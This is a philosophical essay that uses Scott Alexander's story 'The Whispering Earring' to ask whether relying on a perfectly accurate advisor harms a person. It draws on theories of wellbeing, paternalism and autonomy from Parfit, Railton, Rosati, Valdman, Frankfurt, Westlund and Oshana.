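# Relying on an advisor who is always right: paternalism, preference satisfaction and autonomy

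## The advisor who is always right: the story and the terms

People who warn against relying too much on advice from doctors, friends, lawyers or software usually worry about its quality. The advisor may be mistaken, know too little about the person asking, or have something to sell. Moral philosophers can also ask whether someone who relied on advice that was always good could still come to harm, and what the harm would be. An answer has to draw on theories of wellbeing, which concern what makes a life go well, and on theories of autonomy and paternalism, which concern the value of running one's own life and the limits on acting for somebody else's good.

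The *advisor* gives advice, and the *advisee* receives it and remains free to refuse it. Advice is *perfectly accurate* if following it is always better for the advisee, by her own preferences and values, than doing what she would have chosen unaided. It need not be the best possible advice. *Reliance* is regularly acting on advice without working the matter out oneself. *Deference* is believing or doing something because the advisor says so, without understanding the reasons. A man who does what his accountant recommends, once she has explained why, relies on her but does not defer to her.

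### The Whispering Earring

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2012) told the short story now known as "The Whispering Earring" in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, a blog post of 3 October. He wrote it as a fragment of a chronicle from an invented city, Til Iosophrang. The earring is a small topaz tetrahedron on a gold wire. When someone puts it on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion. From then on, it whispers advice in the same form whenever she has a decision to make.

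The earring is always right, but it does not always give the best advice possible. It will not necessarily make its wearer king, or help her cure the miseries of the world. Its advice is only ever better than what she would have come up with on her own. Nor does it steer her towards some foreign goal. A wearer whom success at work would make happiest hears how to succeed. A wearer who would be happiest doing the job badly and spending the rest of the day daydreaming in bed hears that instead. A chronicle called the Book of Dark Waves gives the histories of 274 past wearers, and it contains no case of a wearer who regretted following the advice and no case of one who disobeyed and did not regret it. (Strictly, anyone who kept the earring on had already disobeyed it once.)

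Reliance on the earring deepens in three stages. At first it advises only on major life decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know the wearer, it also advises on daily choices, such as when to go to sleep and what to eat for breakfast, and the breakfast is exactly what she wanted, though she had not known it. Finally it switches to its own language, a rapid series of hisses and clicks that give instructions for single muscle movements, such as "Contract your biceps muscle about thirty-five percent of the way". The sounds are alien at first, but she starts to understand them, and before long she responds out of habit, as unthinkingly as a person jumps at a shout.

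The stages differ in how much they leave for the wearer to do. Someone who hears "become a soldier" still has to find a recruiting office, get through training and decide how to treat the other recruits. When the advice covers daily choices, she no longer decides for herself what to do, but she still hears and understands each suggestion and could refuse it. Muscle-by-muscle advice gives her no chance to do this. An advisee is by definition free to refuse, so it is doubtful whether a person whose arm moves by reflex when the earring clicks is still an advisee.

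After that, the earring's behaviour does not change. The wearer lives an "abnormally successful life" and usually ends up rich and much loved in her community, with a large and happy family.

A visitor named Kadmi Rachumion then checks the records, hears from every wearer still alive, and finds that the earring always began by telling people to take it off. After some questioning, the Priests of Beauty admit that the corpses of wearers had curiously deformed brains. The neocortex, the outer layer heavily involved in planning and deliberation, had wasted away, and most of what remained was an overgrown mid- and lower brain, especially the parts that handle reflexes. Kadmi puts the earring on, questions it for two hours in three languages, takes it off, and recommends that the city lock it in the deepest part of its treasure vaults, which the city does. Alexander never reveals what the earring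 told Kadmi. At the end of the story, a commentator remarks that human foolishness is fortunate, since people would otherwise have no use for the little freedom they possess. He cites an old book's rule that one must never take the shortest path between two points.

### What "better for you" could mean

Alexander describes the aim of the earring's advice in three ways: it tells the wearer what will make her happiest, it gives advice she will not regret following, and its muscle movements serve "whatever your goals at that moment may be". These are different standards, though in ordinary talk people tend to treat them as the same, because someone who is happy with how things went usually has few regrets and usually got what she was after. The choice of a job shows the difference.

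Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, mentions the case of a highly paid job many miles from one's friends and family. Suppose a woman has such an offer, and also a modest one near home. Her current goal is to earn as much as she can, so an advisor serving that goal would recommend the distant job. She would be lonely there, though, so an advisor aiming at her happiness would recommend the job near home. An advisor trying to spare her regret could recommend either, because ten years in either place might turn her into someone equally glad to have chosen it. An advisor who is always right has to be right by some standard, but nobody in the story of that advisor has to pick one, because there all three happen to agree.

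Philosophers use the word *wellbeing* for what is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means. Wealth is the standard example of a mere means, and it appears in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). The higher salary therefore does not itself make the woman's life better, though what it brings might. Most writers follow the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting theories of wellbeing into three families, which imply different advice for her.

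*Hedonism* is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure chiefly by how long it lasts and how intense it is. A hedonist would tell the woman to add up the pleasures of each job and subtract the pains, including those of the evenings alone, the work and the Sunday lunches with her sister, and then choose the job with the higher total.

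On a *preference-satisfaction account*, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she prefers. If she prefers the distant job, it is the better one for her, even if she will enjoy it less. Many defenders of this view hold an *informed-preference account*, which counts only the preferences she would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. If she would lose all interest in the distant job once she learned what the evenings there are like, her present wish for it does not count.

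According to *objective-list accounts*, certain things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. These often include friendship, knowledge and achievement. Crisp mentions the psychologist Martin Seligman, who has proposed positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. If the woman loses her friendships by taking the distant job, an objective-list theorist counts that as bad for her even if she never misses them.

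The story's wording is loose compared with these theories. Parfit also uses the word "happiest" in the definitions that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces, where it describes hedonism. But as Crisp points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some writers have used a person's happiness to mean the whole balance of good and bad in her life, whatever the goods are. If that is what the earring tracks, "happiest" just means "best off" and fits any of the theories. Parfit's version of the desire theory concerns what would best fulfil someone's desires *throughout his life*. A device that served only the goals of the moment could fail badly by that measure, since the woman's wish to earn as much as possible may not last.

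### Autonomy and paternalism

*Autonomy* is shaping one's life by one's own values and choices. The woman exercises it when she asks herself how much her friends and the money matter to her, and then accepts one of the offers. Values and choices usually go together, but they can separate. If her father accepts a job on her behalf and it happens to fit everything she cares about, her life accords with her values although she did not choose it. She could also toss a coin, which is choosing in a sense, but without consulting her values. Someone who has come to rely heavily on the earring looks more like the woman whose father chose for her, and much of the disagreement about such a person is over whether a good fit with her values is enough.

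How autonomy bears on wellbeing depends on the theory of wellbeing. For a hedonist, deciding for oneself matters only so far as it is pleasant or leads to pleasure. For a preference theorist, it matters if the person wants it. An objective-list theorist can include it on the list of things that are good for a person, in which case a woman who lets her father decide loses something even if she is relieved. One can also value autonomy without treating it as part of wellbeing, unless one accepts *welfarism*, the view that wellbeing is the only value.

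*Paternalism* is interfering with a person, without her consent, for her own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions: one person's act or omission interferes with another's liberty or autonomy; he does it without her consent; and he does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. Suppose the woman's brother deletes the email with the distant offer because he thinks she would be lonely. That is paternalism even if she never finds out, because Dworkin requires only that she did not consent, not that she objected. If the brother had deleted it to keep a babysitter close at hand, the act would have been selfish and not paternalistic, and if he had only told her that she would be lonely, he would have been giving her advice.

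Defenders of paternalism disagree about how far it may go. *Soft paternalism* permits interference only where a person's choice is ignorant, impaired or otherwise not fully voluntary. The brother may delay her acceptance if the firm is a fraud and she does not know it, but if she knows and still wants to go, he must let her. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop her even then. Dworkin also distinguishes interference with a person's means from interference with her ends. Someone who corrects only means might stop her from taking the distant job if she most wanted to see her family every week and had misjudged the journey. Someone willing to correct ends might stop her because he thinks it is a mistake to put money above family.

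The earring corrects only how the wearer pursues her goals. By stipulation it has no goal of its own to impose, and she chose to put it on. So it is not obvious that its whispering is paternalistic, or that she would have any complaint against it if it were.

### What Alexander meant, and what readers took from it

Alexander's own account of the story surprised some of its readers. In an August 2025 Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces, a commenter quotes his follow-up post and links to an archive copy from 7 October 2012, four days after the story appeared. According to this second-hand quotation, Alexander wrote that the parable was "about the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself", and denied that it was about technology that is not truly part of the user.

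Another participant in the same frontpage thread reports that Alexander had begun by conceding that the parable did not work, and argues that the text cannot support the meaning he intended. The participant's reason is that the earring has a mind of its own, whereas a person who made equally good decisions herself would be developing her brain. This seems right about the wasted neocortexes, but the closing commentary fits Alexander's account rather well. If freedom is valuable only to people who do not already know the best path, then never going wrong would be a misfortune even for someone who managed it without help.

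Most readers have taken the story as a warning about dependence. The essay *Contra the usual interpretation of the Whispering Earring* gives the usual moral as "do not hand your agency to a benevolent-seeming optimizer", then argues against it. *Sadly the Whispering Earring*, a typical example of the usual reading, describes the bargain as getting everything you ever wanted in exchange for your agency, and applies it to its author's use of the chatbot Claude as a diary.

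This reading depends a lot on the ruined brains, which make the story a less precise test than it could be. One early commenter under Alexander's post complained that the ruined brains were so obviously bad that nobody would be tempted. He proposed a pair of glasses instead. They make salad taste wonderful, swindlers look like swindlers, and people who would make good partners look more beautiful than anyone else. A knob sets the strength anywhere from 0 to 1. The glasses don't whisper advice, and the wearer makes every decision herself, based on what she sees. The commenter expected the glasses to change the brain eventually too, but found it much harder to say what the wearer would lose.

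### The question

The ordinary reasons for distrusting an advisor don't apply here, because the stipulations say that this one makes no errors, has no bias, does not manipulate and has no aims of its own. The stipulations should also rule out the possibility that the wearer has stopped having experiences. When a reader suggested that the earring turns people into "p-zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that behave like people but have no inner life, Alexander replied that he could not be certain this was wrong but would not expect it.

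The definition of perfectly accurate advice still has a gap, because it compares each suggestion with what the advisee would have chosen unaided *at that point*, and her unaided choices may get worse as she relies on the advisor. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, the woman's own decisions would average 50 today and, with practice, 80 in twenty years. An advisor that always beats her by 5 starts her at 55. If she relies on it and her own judgement falls to 30, it can still beat her by 5 and leave her at 35. Every suggestion would be better than her own idea, yet she would have done far better never to have listened. Another early commenter on the story saw this, and said that her crucial question was whether the earring helps or hinders growth.

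Alexander stipulates that the wearers' lives go abnormally well as a whole, not just choice by choice. The hard version of the question includes the same assumption. Each suggestion is better than what the advisee would have done, and her life as a whole contains more of what she wants and enjoys than it otherwise would have. Someone who still thinks she has been harmed could argue that there is more to wellbeing than wants and enjoyments. Or he could argue that the harm is not a loss of wellbeing, but then he must explain what kind of harm it is.

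Readers took sides within hours. One wrote that she did not care who lived such a life, as long as somebody did. Alexander asked whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat her brain, absorb her goals and then live about the same life, only better. Philosophers and other writers have since defended three broad positions. The first is that nothing of value is lost, because an advisee who gets more of what she wants and enjoys has no ground for complaint. The second is that she loses autonomy, because she no longer runs her own life. The third is that she loses competence and achievement, because she can no longer judge well without the advisor and can take little credit for what goes right. The earring's three stages challenge all three positions. Those who see a harm have to say whether it is already there when the earring recommends a career, and those who see none have to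 accept that there is still none when its clicks move the wearer's arm.

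## The view that nothing of value is lost

On a preference-satisfaction account, relying on the advisor makes a person's life go better because she gets more of what she prefers, over her life as a whole, than she would have without it. To conclude that the advisor does her no harm, one must also assume that something harms a person only if it makes her life go worse than it otherwise would have. Most people accept this assumption in ordinary cases. For example, a dentist who causes an hour of pain to save a tooth has not, on balance, harmed the patient.

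By stipulation, the advisee gets more of what she prefers, so an opponent has to reject either the account of wellbeing or the assumption about harm. A hedonist can make the same argument with pleasure in place of preferences, but an objective-list theorist can make it only if the advisee loses nothing on the theorist's list when someone else does the thinking.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life a success must not be completely alien to her own. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* places this intuition at the root of all desire-based theories. One of the earring's wearers wanted a large family and the affection of her town, and she has both. If we told her that her life had gone badly, she could reasonably ask by whose standard.

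### What she wants and what she would want

The simplest version of the account takes a person's preferences as they are. An advisor who serves them is like a very good travel agent. The client says where she wants to go, and the agent, who knows more than she does about routes and hotels, is not entitled to tell her that she wants to go somewhere else.

But people often want things that do them no good. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. A defender of actual preferences can reply that she presumably wants the marriage because she expects companionship from it. If only what she wants for its own sake counts, an advisor can tell her not to marry him and still serve her actual preferences.

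This answer works less well for things a person has never come across. Sobel's other example is pineapple, which he might turn out to love. One can say that he already prefers pleasant tastes to dull ones and that pineapple serves that preference. It is harder to identify an existing preference that friendship would serve for a man who has never had a close friend and does not think he is missing anything.

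Cases like these lead many philosophers to the informed-preference account. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with changes of mind that nearly everyone would call progress. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. If learning more improves our preferences in this way, it is natural to think that the preferences that matter are those we would have if we were fully informed.

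This version gives an advisor much more authority, because the advisor can be right about what the advisee should want as well as how to get it. The woman who wants a highly paid job far from home, for example, would lose interest in it if she knew what her evenings there would be like. An advisor could describe those evenings in detail until she no longer wanted the job, or it could just say, "Better for you if you stay here," as the earring does. On the informed-preference account, both methods lead to the same job and an equally good life, though the first takes longer.

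But the second method can leave her, at least for a while, with a job she doesn't want. If she complains, the theorist has to tell her she is mistaken about her own good. This weakens the argument that nothing is lost, which began from the idea that someone who has what she wants has no ground for complaint. The actual-preference version of the argument keeps that idea but has trouble with the man who has never had a friend. The informed-preference version accounts for him well, but it implies the advisor can be right while the advisee sincerely objects. Alexander's story hides the choice between these versions, because his wearers always turn out to want what they get.

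### The advisor who defines your good

*Ideal-advisor accounts* define what is good for you as what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you actually are. Peter Railton gave the best-known version in "Moral Realism" (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his condition would want him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

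Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, formulates Railton's view as the claim that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The double "want" matters because a fully informed Lonnie, who knows where everything in town is, has no use for a map but would want the actual Lonnie to want one.

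The Australian philosopher Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action, which cover more than wellbeing. On his view, you have reason to do what your fully rational self would advise you to do. His example is a squash player so angry after a humiliating defeat that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. The player's fully rational self, being calm, would walk over and shake hands. The actual player would lose his temper if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Smith also expects all fully rational people to end up wanting the same things. Railton does not, so his account leaves more room for one person's good to differ from another's.

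The responses of these imaginary advisors constitute your good, while the earring can at best detect it. Kurt Norlin (1995) explains theories of this kind by comparing them with the standard account of colour, on which being yellow is a matter of how a thing would look to the right sort of viewer in the right conditions. That viewer's response determines what counts as yellow, whereas a colour meter in a paint shop at best reliably detects it. If the meter broke, lemons would stay the same colour. *Against Utilitarianism*, a discussion thread on the LessWrong forum, quotes a passage that draws the same distinction more generally: a response may track an independent fact about what we have reason to do, or it may constitute that fact. According to the passage, philosophers who appeal to idealised responses usually mean the latter.

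Ideal-advisor accounts define a person's good as what her informed self would want for her. If such an account is true and the earring's whispers match what the wearer's informed self would want, she acts against her own good whenever she disobeys. A critic could not then say that the advice was correct but bad for her to follow. The critic could still say that her informed self would sometimes want her to work things out alone, but in those cases an accurate earring would let her do so.

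Shemmer argues that Railton's formula needs a limit, because my informed self cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. There has to be some way I could rationally come to want it. Lonnie may have every reason to believe that milk will settle his stomach, so what his informed self can reasonably want for him depends on what information it could reliably convey to him. A long record of being right is itself a reason to accept an advisor's next suggestion, even if the advisor gives no reasons and says only "Better for you if you drink the broth," but only an experienced wearer has that record.

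### Whether one self could compare all your possible lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full information approach is unworkable. Rosati (1995) makes a related attack in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She starts from choices between very different paths, such as a secular life and a religious one, or a life in the arts and a life in business. Each path would make us a different person, with different loves and hates, and whichever we took, we would come to value some of what it contained. She asks how we are supposed to compare these paths.

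In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin explains the difficulty with ice cream. Choosing between licorice and peach is easy in principle, because the flavor you eat does not affect your tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because appreciating the first from the inside requires sensibilities that a person would have to lack to appreciate the second from the inside. An ideal advisor would have to appreciate both. Rosati thinks it would have to be so adaptable that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer one life to the other.

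Sobel makes a similar point about an Amish life. Not knowing other ways of living at first hand is part of what that life is like for someone raised in it. A self who has sampled many other lives knows too much to find out what this is like. The self could forget each life before trying the next, but it would eventually have to remember them all together to judge between them, and then the original difficulty returns. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these accounts idealise away play a large part in our ability to value things as we do. Murphy compares this with a familiar complaint about John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. His critics said that such choosers had been stripped of too much to be able to choose.

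How far Rosati's arguments undermine ideal-advisor theories is open to dispute. Norlin points out that she shows only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. He also thinks that her arguments apply only to theories on which "full" information means everything there is to know about one's options. A theory could instead require everything that the person herself is capable of knowing. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account based on what she calls "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

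To count as perfectly accurate, an external advisor only has to recommend something better than what the advisee would have done. It can therefore compare two options at a time instead of surveying all possible lives. For example, someone can know that she would enjoy porridge more than toast this morning without being able to take on the outlook of every life she could lead.

But Rosati's worry applies to some choices. Suppose a woman is choosing between becoming a nun and becoming a trader, and in either life she would be glad of her choice and slightly appalled by the alternative. If she has no standpoint from which to rank the two lives, neither is better for her by her own standards, and an advisor has no right answer to give. This is an objection to judging the lives by her own standards rather than to the advisor, but an accurate advisor would have to avoid recommending either one.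 It could still warn her against a third career that both the nun and the trader would have hated.

Most readers find the earring's career advice fairly harmless and its muscle-by-muscle instructions horrifying. Yet the claim that its advice is better is strongest for the muscle instructions, because a hand either reaches the cup or it doesn't, and weakest for a question like whether to become a soldier.

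### Whether you would have reason to care

In her other objection, Rosati grants that an ideal advisor could exist but questions why anyone should listen to it. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin illustrates the problem with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To know everything about her options, her informed self has to know how much this hurts her friends, which requires empathizing with them. Her informed self therefore wants her to be more tactful, but if she has very little empathy herself, this doesn't move her. Norlin compares her to a man who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would like him to order the black bottom pie.

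Applied to a real advisor, the objection conflates two doubts that the person being advised might have. She might doubt that the advice is correct, and a good track record can resolve that doubt. Or she might accept that it is correct, in the sense that her informed self would want this for her, and still see no value in it for herself. The track record does not help with this second doubt if she does not care about what the advisor has succeeded at.

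An advisor who serves the preferences she already has avoids the problem, so the objection applies only to the informed-preference version of the no-loss view. Defenders of that version have to show that what her informed self would want for her has some authority over her.

Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis written in reply to Rosati, tries to show this by widening what counts as a person's own motivation. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that someone's ideals for herself are among her motives. The tactless woman may wish she were kinder, even though her friends' feelings seldom move her. If so, she has a reason of her own to listen to a kinder self. This is a good reply for people with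 such ideals, but it gives no such reason to a tactless woman who is content as she is.

*On the limits of idealized values* is more sceptical. It accepts that someone who already values a thing can be wrong about how to get it, and that she can give the attitudes of hypothetical beings as much authority as she chooses. But it doubts that her idealised values give her a single privileged standard, and argues that at some point a person must actively create herself instead of trying to approximate her idealised self. If that is right, an advisor can correct many of the woman's mistakes, but some of her choices have no right answer for it to give.

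Rosati's and Sobel's objections leave much of the no-loss view intact. They apply mainly to the idea that an all-knowing version of a person defines her good. The case for relying on an advisor who helps someone get what she already cares about does not depend on that idea, and such an advisor would help with most of the decisions a person makes in a week.

### Outsourcing self-government

Someone could agree that the advisee is better off but still think that running her own life was valuable in itself. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* lists several philosophers who have criticised autonomy and related values, including Onora O'Neill and Mikhail Valdman. In "Outsourcing Self-Government" (*Ethics*, 2010), Valdman considers a person who has others make her decisions for her, knowing her values and serving them. He argues that self-government, in the sense of making those decisions oneself, is valuable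 only for what it brings.

The case is strong because it removes the other losses that usually come with losing control of one's decisions. Whoever takes over may have ends of his own, misunderstand the person's ends, or make her miserable, and these harms are enough to explain what is terrible about being a slave. They cannot explain what is wrong when the people in charge serve only her values, and serve them better than she could. An opponent has to name something else that is missing. If he can name only the fact that she did not make the decisions herself, he has restated what Valdman denies.

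In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, David Enoch (2023) divides autonomy into *sovereignty*, which is having the final say over one's life, and *non-alienation*, which is living in accord with one's deep commitments, however that comes about. Enoch finds a similar distinction in Valdman, who thinks that sovereignty, as Valdman understands it, has no value. Enoch disagrees, and he challenges anyone who sides with Valdman to watch a scene from the television comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and insist that the hostess's autonomy is in no sense compromised.

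The most common argument against Valdman's conclusion is that we must value our autonomy for its own sake, because we would not let others make our important choices even if we believed they would choose better. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* challenges this argument with two cases. In both, experts offer to choose a person's spouse and career, and studies show that people are more satisfied with marriages and jobs that experts chose for them than with those they chose themselves.

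The first person, A, badly wants a good marriage and a satisfying job, and has failed for years to find either. She would plausibly welcome the offer. But suppose she turns it down, divorces twice, comes to hate her work, and drinks. A friend asks whether anything in her life has value, and A says she can be proud of one thing: "it is *me* who has brought about this disaster!" The author thinks that nobody could take this answer seriously, but that we should be able to if autonomy were valuable apart from what it does for us.

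The case is funny and fairly persuasive, but it proves less than it seems to. A may value her autonomy but value a decent marriage more. The author replies that his opponents make a stronger claim, that people care so much about making their own choices that they would refuse better ones. That reply is fair against those opponents, but a more modest opponent could say that autonomy is worth something but not that much, or that it adds value only to choices that turn out tolerably well. On the second suggestion, the author argues that bad choices are worse for us the more they are our own, as when someone autonomously does what she herself considers a terrible crime. That seems right about the crime, but it leaves open whether a good choice is better because it is one's own.

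The second person, B, is the better test. She is engaged to a man she likes very much and has a career she enjoys, and the experts could improve on both only a little. If she refuses, the author can explain her refusal in two ways without appealing to the value of autonomy. She is attached to her fiancé and her job, and she may doubt that the experts would do better in her particular case, whatever the studies show. He would refuse too, and when he examines his reluctance he finds only distrust. People differ, and knowing what would be good for someone takes a lot of specific knowledge about her.

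Neither explanation applies if the advisor is perfectly accurate. It makes no errors, so B has no reason to distrust it. Because it judges by her own preferences, which include her love for this particular man, it would recommend somebody else only if she would be better off, by those preferences, after losing him. If B fully believed this and still hesitated, her hesitation would be some evidence that she values deciding for its own sake. The author could reply that hardly anyone can fully believe it, since everyone's experience is of advisors who make mistakes. B's hesitation could therefore come from valuing the decision itself or from doubting the advisor, and the author's introspective report is evidence from only one person.

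He also argues that delegating a choice can itself be an autonomous act, and this argument does not depend on anyone's reluctance. If nobody tricks or coerces A into accepting the experts' offer, she remains self-governing after she accepts, just as a patient who agrees to an operation remains autonomous without choosing each of the surgeon's movements. She may even become more autonomous, since her life now goes more as she wants. He rejects the objection that she is no longer in control, arguing that she keeps control at least as long as she can withdraw her consent.

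That condition fits some stages of reliance on the earring better than others. A wearer who hears "become a soldier" can think it over for a week and take the earring off. Once she responds to clicks by reflex, it is unclear when or how she could change her mind. The author makes an exception for patients under heavy anaesthetic, who cannot withdraw consent during the operation, but they lose control for only a few hours and agreed to it beforehand. A wearer might also agree beforehand to every stage of relying on the earring. The argument from consent would then rest on one decision she made long ago, when she could still deliberate, and not on any control she has now.

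### The preference for deciding for oneself

An obvious reply to all these arguments is that many people want to make their own decisions as well as get good outcomes, and an advisor who takes over their decisions frustrates that want. A preference theorist has no reason to deny this, because a wish about how one's own decisions are made is a preference like any other, and it is plainly about one's own life.

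Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, the job the woman would choose herself is worth 50 to her and the job the advisor would choose is worth 55, leaving aside how she arrives at either. Suppose also that choosing for herself matters to her, so that taking the advice lowers her score by 8. Following the advice then leaves her at 47, which is worse, by her own preferences, than the 50 she would have had unaided. The advice was therefore not perfectly accurate. A perfectly accurate advisor would have taken into account her preference for choosing and given no advice.

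If the advisor's choice would give her 70, she ends up at 62 after subtracting the 8. Following the advice is now better for her, though she does give something up. For people like her, the claim that nothing of value is lost is too strong, and a preference theorist should say instead that nothing is lost *on balance*. He can treat other wishes the same way, such as a wish to become a good judge of people or to have earned one's success.

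The 8 counts as it stands on the actual-preference version of the account, but on the informed-preference version it counts only if the woman's wish would survive full information. If she wants to decide for herself because she thinks nobody else could do it as well, her wish is like the thirsty man's wish for the glass of poison, and it should disappear once she understands how good the advisor is. But if she wants to make her own choices whether or not they are the best ones, learning more about the advisor gives her no reason to give up that wish.

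Not everyone wants to choose for themselves. *Expert Paternalism*, a law review article, reports that critics of expert intervention appeal to people's preference for choosing, and replies that in many cases people prefer to leave choices to others. Experiments are needed to find out how many people prefer this, and when. Whatever the numbers, a preference account implies that the harm of relying on the advisor differs from one person to the next, and that someone who doesn't mind relying on it suffers no such harm.

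Imagine two sisters who each wear an earring and have reached the stage of clicks. One always wanted to run her own life and accepted the earring for the sake of her children. The other never cared who made her decisions. A preference theorist has to say that only the first sister gave something up. Many people who find the story disturbing would feel at least as sorry for the second sister and count her indifference as part of what is wrong. The preference theorist can reply that they are judging her by a standard she does not share.

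## The view that the harm is to autonomy

Someone who feels sorry for the sister who never cared who made her decisions must think that running her own life would have been good for her anyway. He then has to say what she lacks, since nobody coerces or deceives her and she approves of the way she lives. Some philosophers of autonomy would say she lacks nothing, because in their view autonomy depends on a person's attitude towards her own motives. Others think it depends on whether she is ready to answer for what she does, or on how much power she actually has over her life. Someone who wears the earring can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

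### The Deferential Wife

The usual test case comes from Thomas Hill's article "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973). Hill's Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to entertain, and moves to a new city for the sake of his job. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him. Michael Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives* (2023), stipulates further that her husband doesn't threaten her, that divorce would not ruin her, and that she would choose to defer to him even if she had excellent alternatives. Garnett admits that few real marriages are like this, but without these stipulations one could attribute her lack of autonomy to her circumstances.

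The wife resembles a contented wearer of the earring, since she is glad to have her decisions made for her. But the husband's wishes serve himself, whereas the earring's advice serves its wearer. To separate the question of who decides from the question of whose ends are served, suppose that the husband chooses her clothes, her guests and her city purely by what *she* cares about, and always chooses well. This removes the objection that she lives for his ends, but not the objection that he decides for her.

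### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt, in a 1971 article on freedom of the will, distinguished between wanting something and wanting to be moved by that desire. An addict who takes a drug may be acting on a craving that he wishes did not move him. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin similarly describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of one's higher-order preferences and values. He also requires that this reflection be free of manipulation.

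By this standard, a woman who has thought about the earring and is content to act on its advice is autonomous. So is the Deferential Wife, if she has reflected on her role and embraces it. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, but Garnett argues that no theory of this type can avoid it. People differ so much that nearly any attitude, including subservience, can belong to someone's deepest self. He calls this the problem of the plastic self. One could say instead that the wife is not autonomous because her values are false, since a wife's interests matter as much as her husband's. Garnett replies that a country can be self-governing even if it governs itself badly, and he sees no reason why people should be different.

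Endorsement easily covers the earring's career advice. It can also cover the daily suggestions, because the wearer doesn't need to reflect on each breakfast if she has reflected on the policy of eating what the earring recommends. The clicks are harder to cover. Frankfurt asks whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, but responding to a click is like jumping at a shout, in that no desire moves her. She might approve of her arm responding to clicks, much as she approves of her heart beating without instructions, but that doesn't make the movement something she does from a motive of her own. Dworkin also asks whether she could still step back and change her mind, and by the last stage she probably could not.

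### Being ready to answer

Andrea Westlund argues that an autonomous person holds herself answerable for the commitments she acts on. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) explains that this takes more than skill at giving reasons. A deeply deferential woman may be able to examine objections and construct arguments, but she does not feel that she owes anyone an answer. When a friend asks why she is giving up her own life to move to another city, she treats the question as one for her husband. If instead she can be drawn into defending the move, and is open to the possibility that she is wrong, she is autonomous on Westlund's view, even if her defence is poor.

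Suppose the friend asks a wearer why she is enlisting, and she answers, "Because the earring told me to." Whether this is deep deference depends on what she says next. If she adds that the earring has been right about forty earlier decisions and that she would rather do well than have the credit for deciding, she is answering on her own behalf. Westlund allows that someone committed to deferring to a particular person may hold herself answerable for that commitment.

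The wearer can justify listening to the earring but not becoming a soldier, because she doesn't know what is good about being a soldier. That matters if the friend's objection is that soldiers kill people. The earring's record shows that its advice turns out well for her, but the friend's objection is about the people she might kill.

In Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Tammy accepts Sam's view about whether eating meat is wrong. She can say that Sam is sensitive and thoughtful, but anyone who questions her wants reasons that concern eating meat. Knutzen accepts that it can be right to take somebody's word for what morality requires when a decision is urgent. But he finds it disappointing if Tammy still holds the belief twenty years later purely on Sam's say-so, whereas nobody would mind if she had relied on Sam that long for a belief about the mating habits of arctic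 foxes. A wearer who enlisted on advice could likewise spend her first months in the army working out what she thinks about war. Knutzen's argument concerns moral questions, though, so it has little bearing on everyday advice about what to eat for breakfast.

The wearer is rich and popular, so perhaps nobody will ever ask her to justify herself. That does not count against her on Westlund's view, because what matters is how she would respond if someone did. At the stage of clicks, she would have trouble responding, because the clicks specify muscles and not purposes. Most people can't explain how they move their fingers, but they can usually say that they are reaching for a cup. The wearer may have to wait and see what her hand is doing.

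### Actual control, and rule by somebody else

Marina Oshana, in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), holds that autonomy requires actual control over one's life, which depends on a person's circumstances and relationships as well as her state of mind. Garnett describes two of her examples, a woman living under the Taliban who has no substantive control over her life and endorses this, and a woman who has such control and wishes she did not. Oshana counts only the second as autonomous, so on her view how each woman feels about her situation does not determine whether she is autonomous.

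On Oshana's view, advice that a person can easily refuse does not reduce her autonomy, provided she has the money and security to act on her refusals. This seems lenient when someone could have refused at any time in forty years and never did. The clicks, however, control the movement of the wearer's arm, so Oshana would say that they take away the wearer's autonomy even if the instructions are kind.

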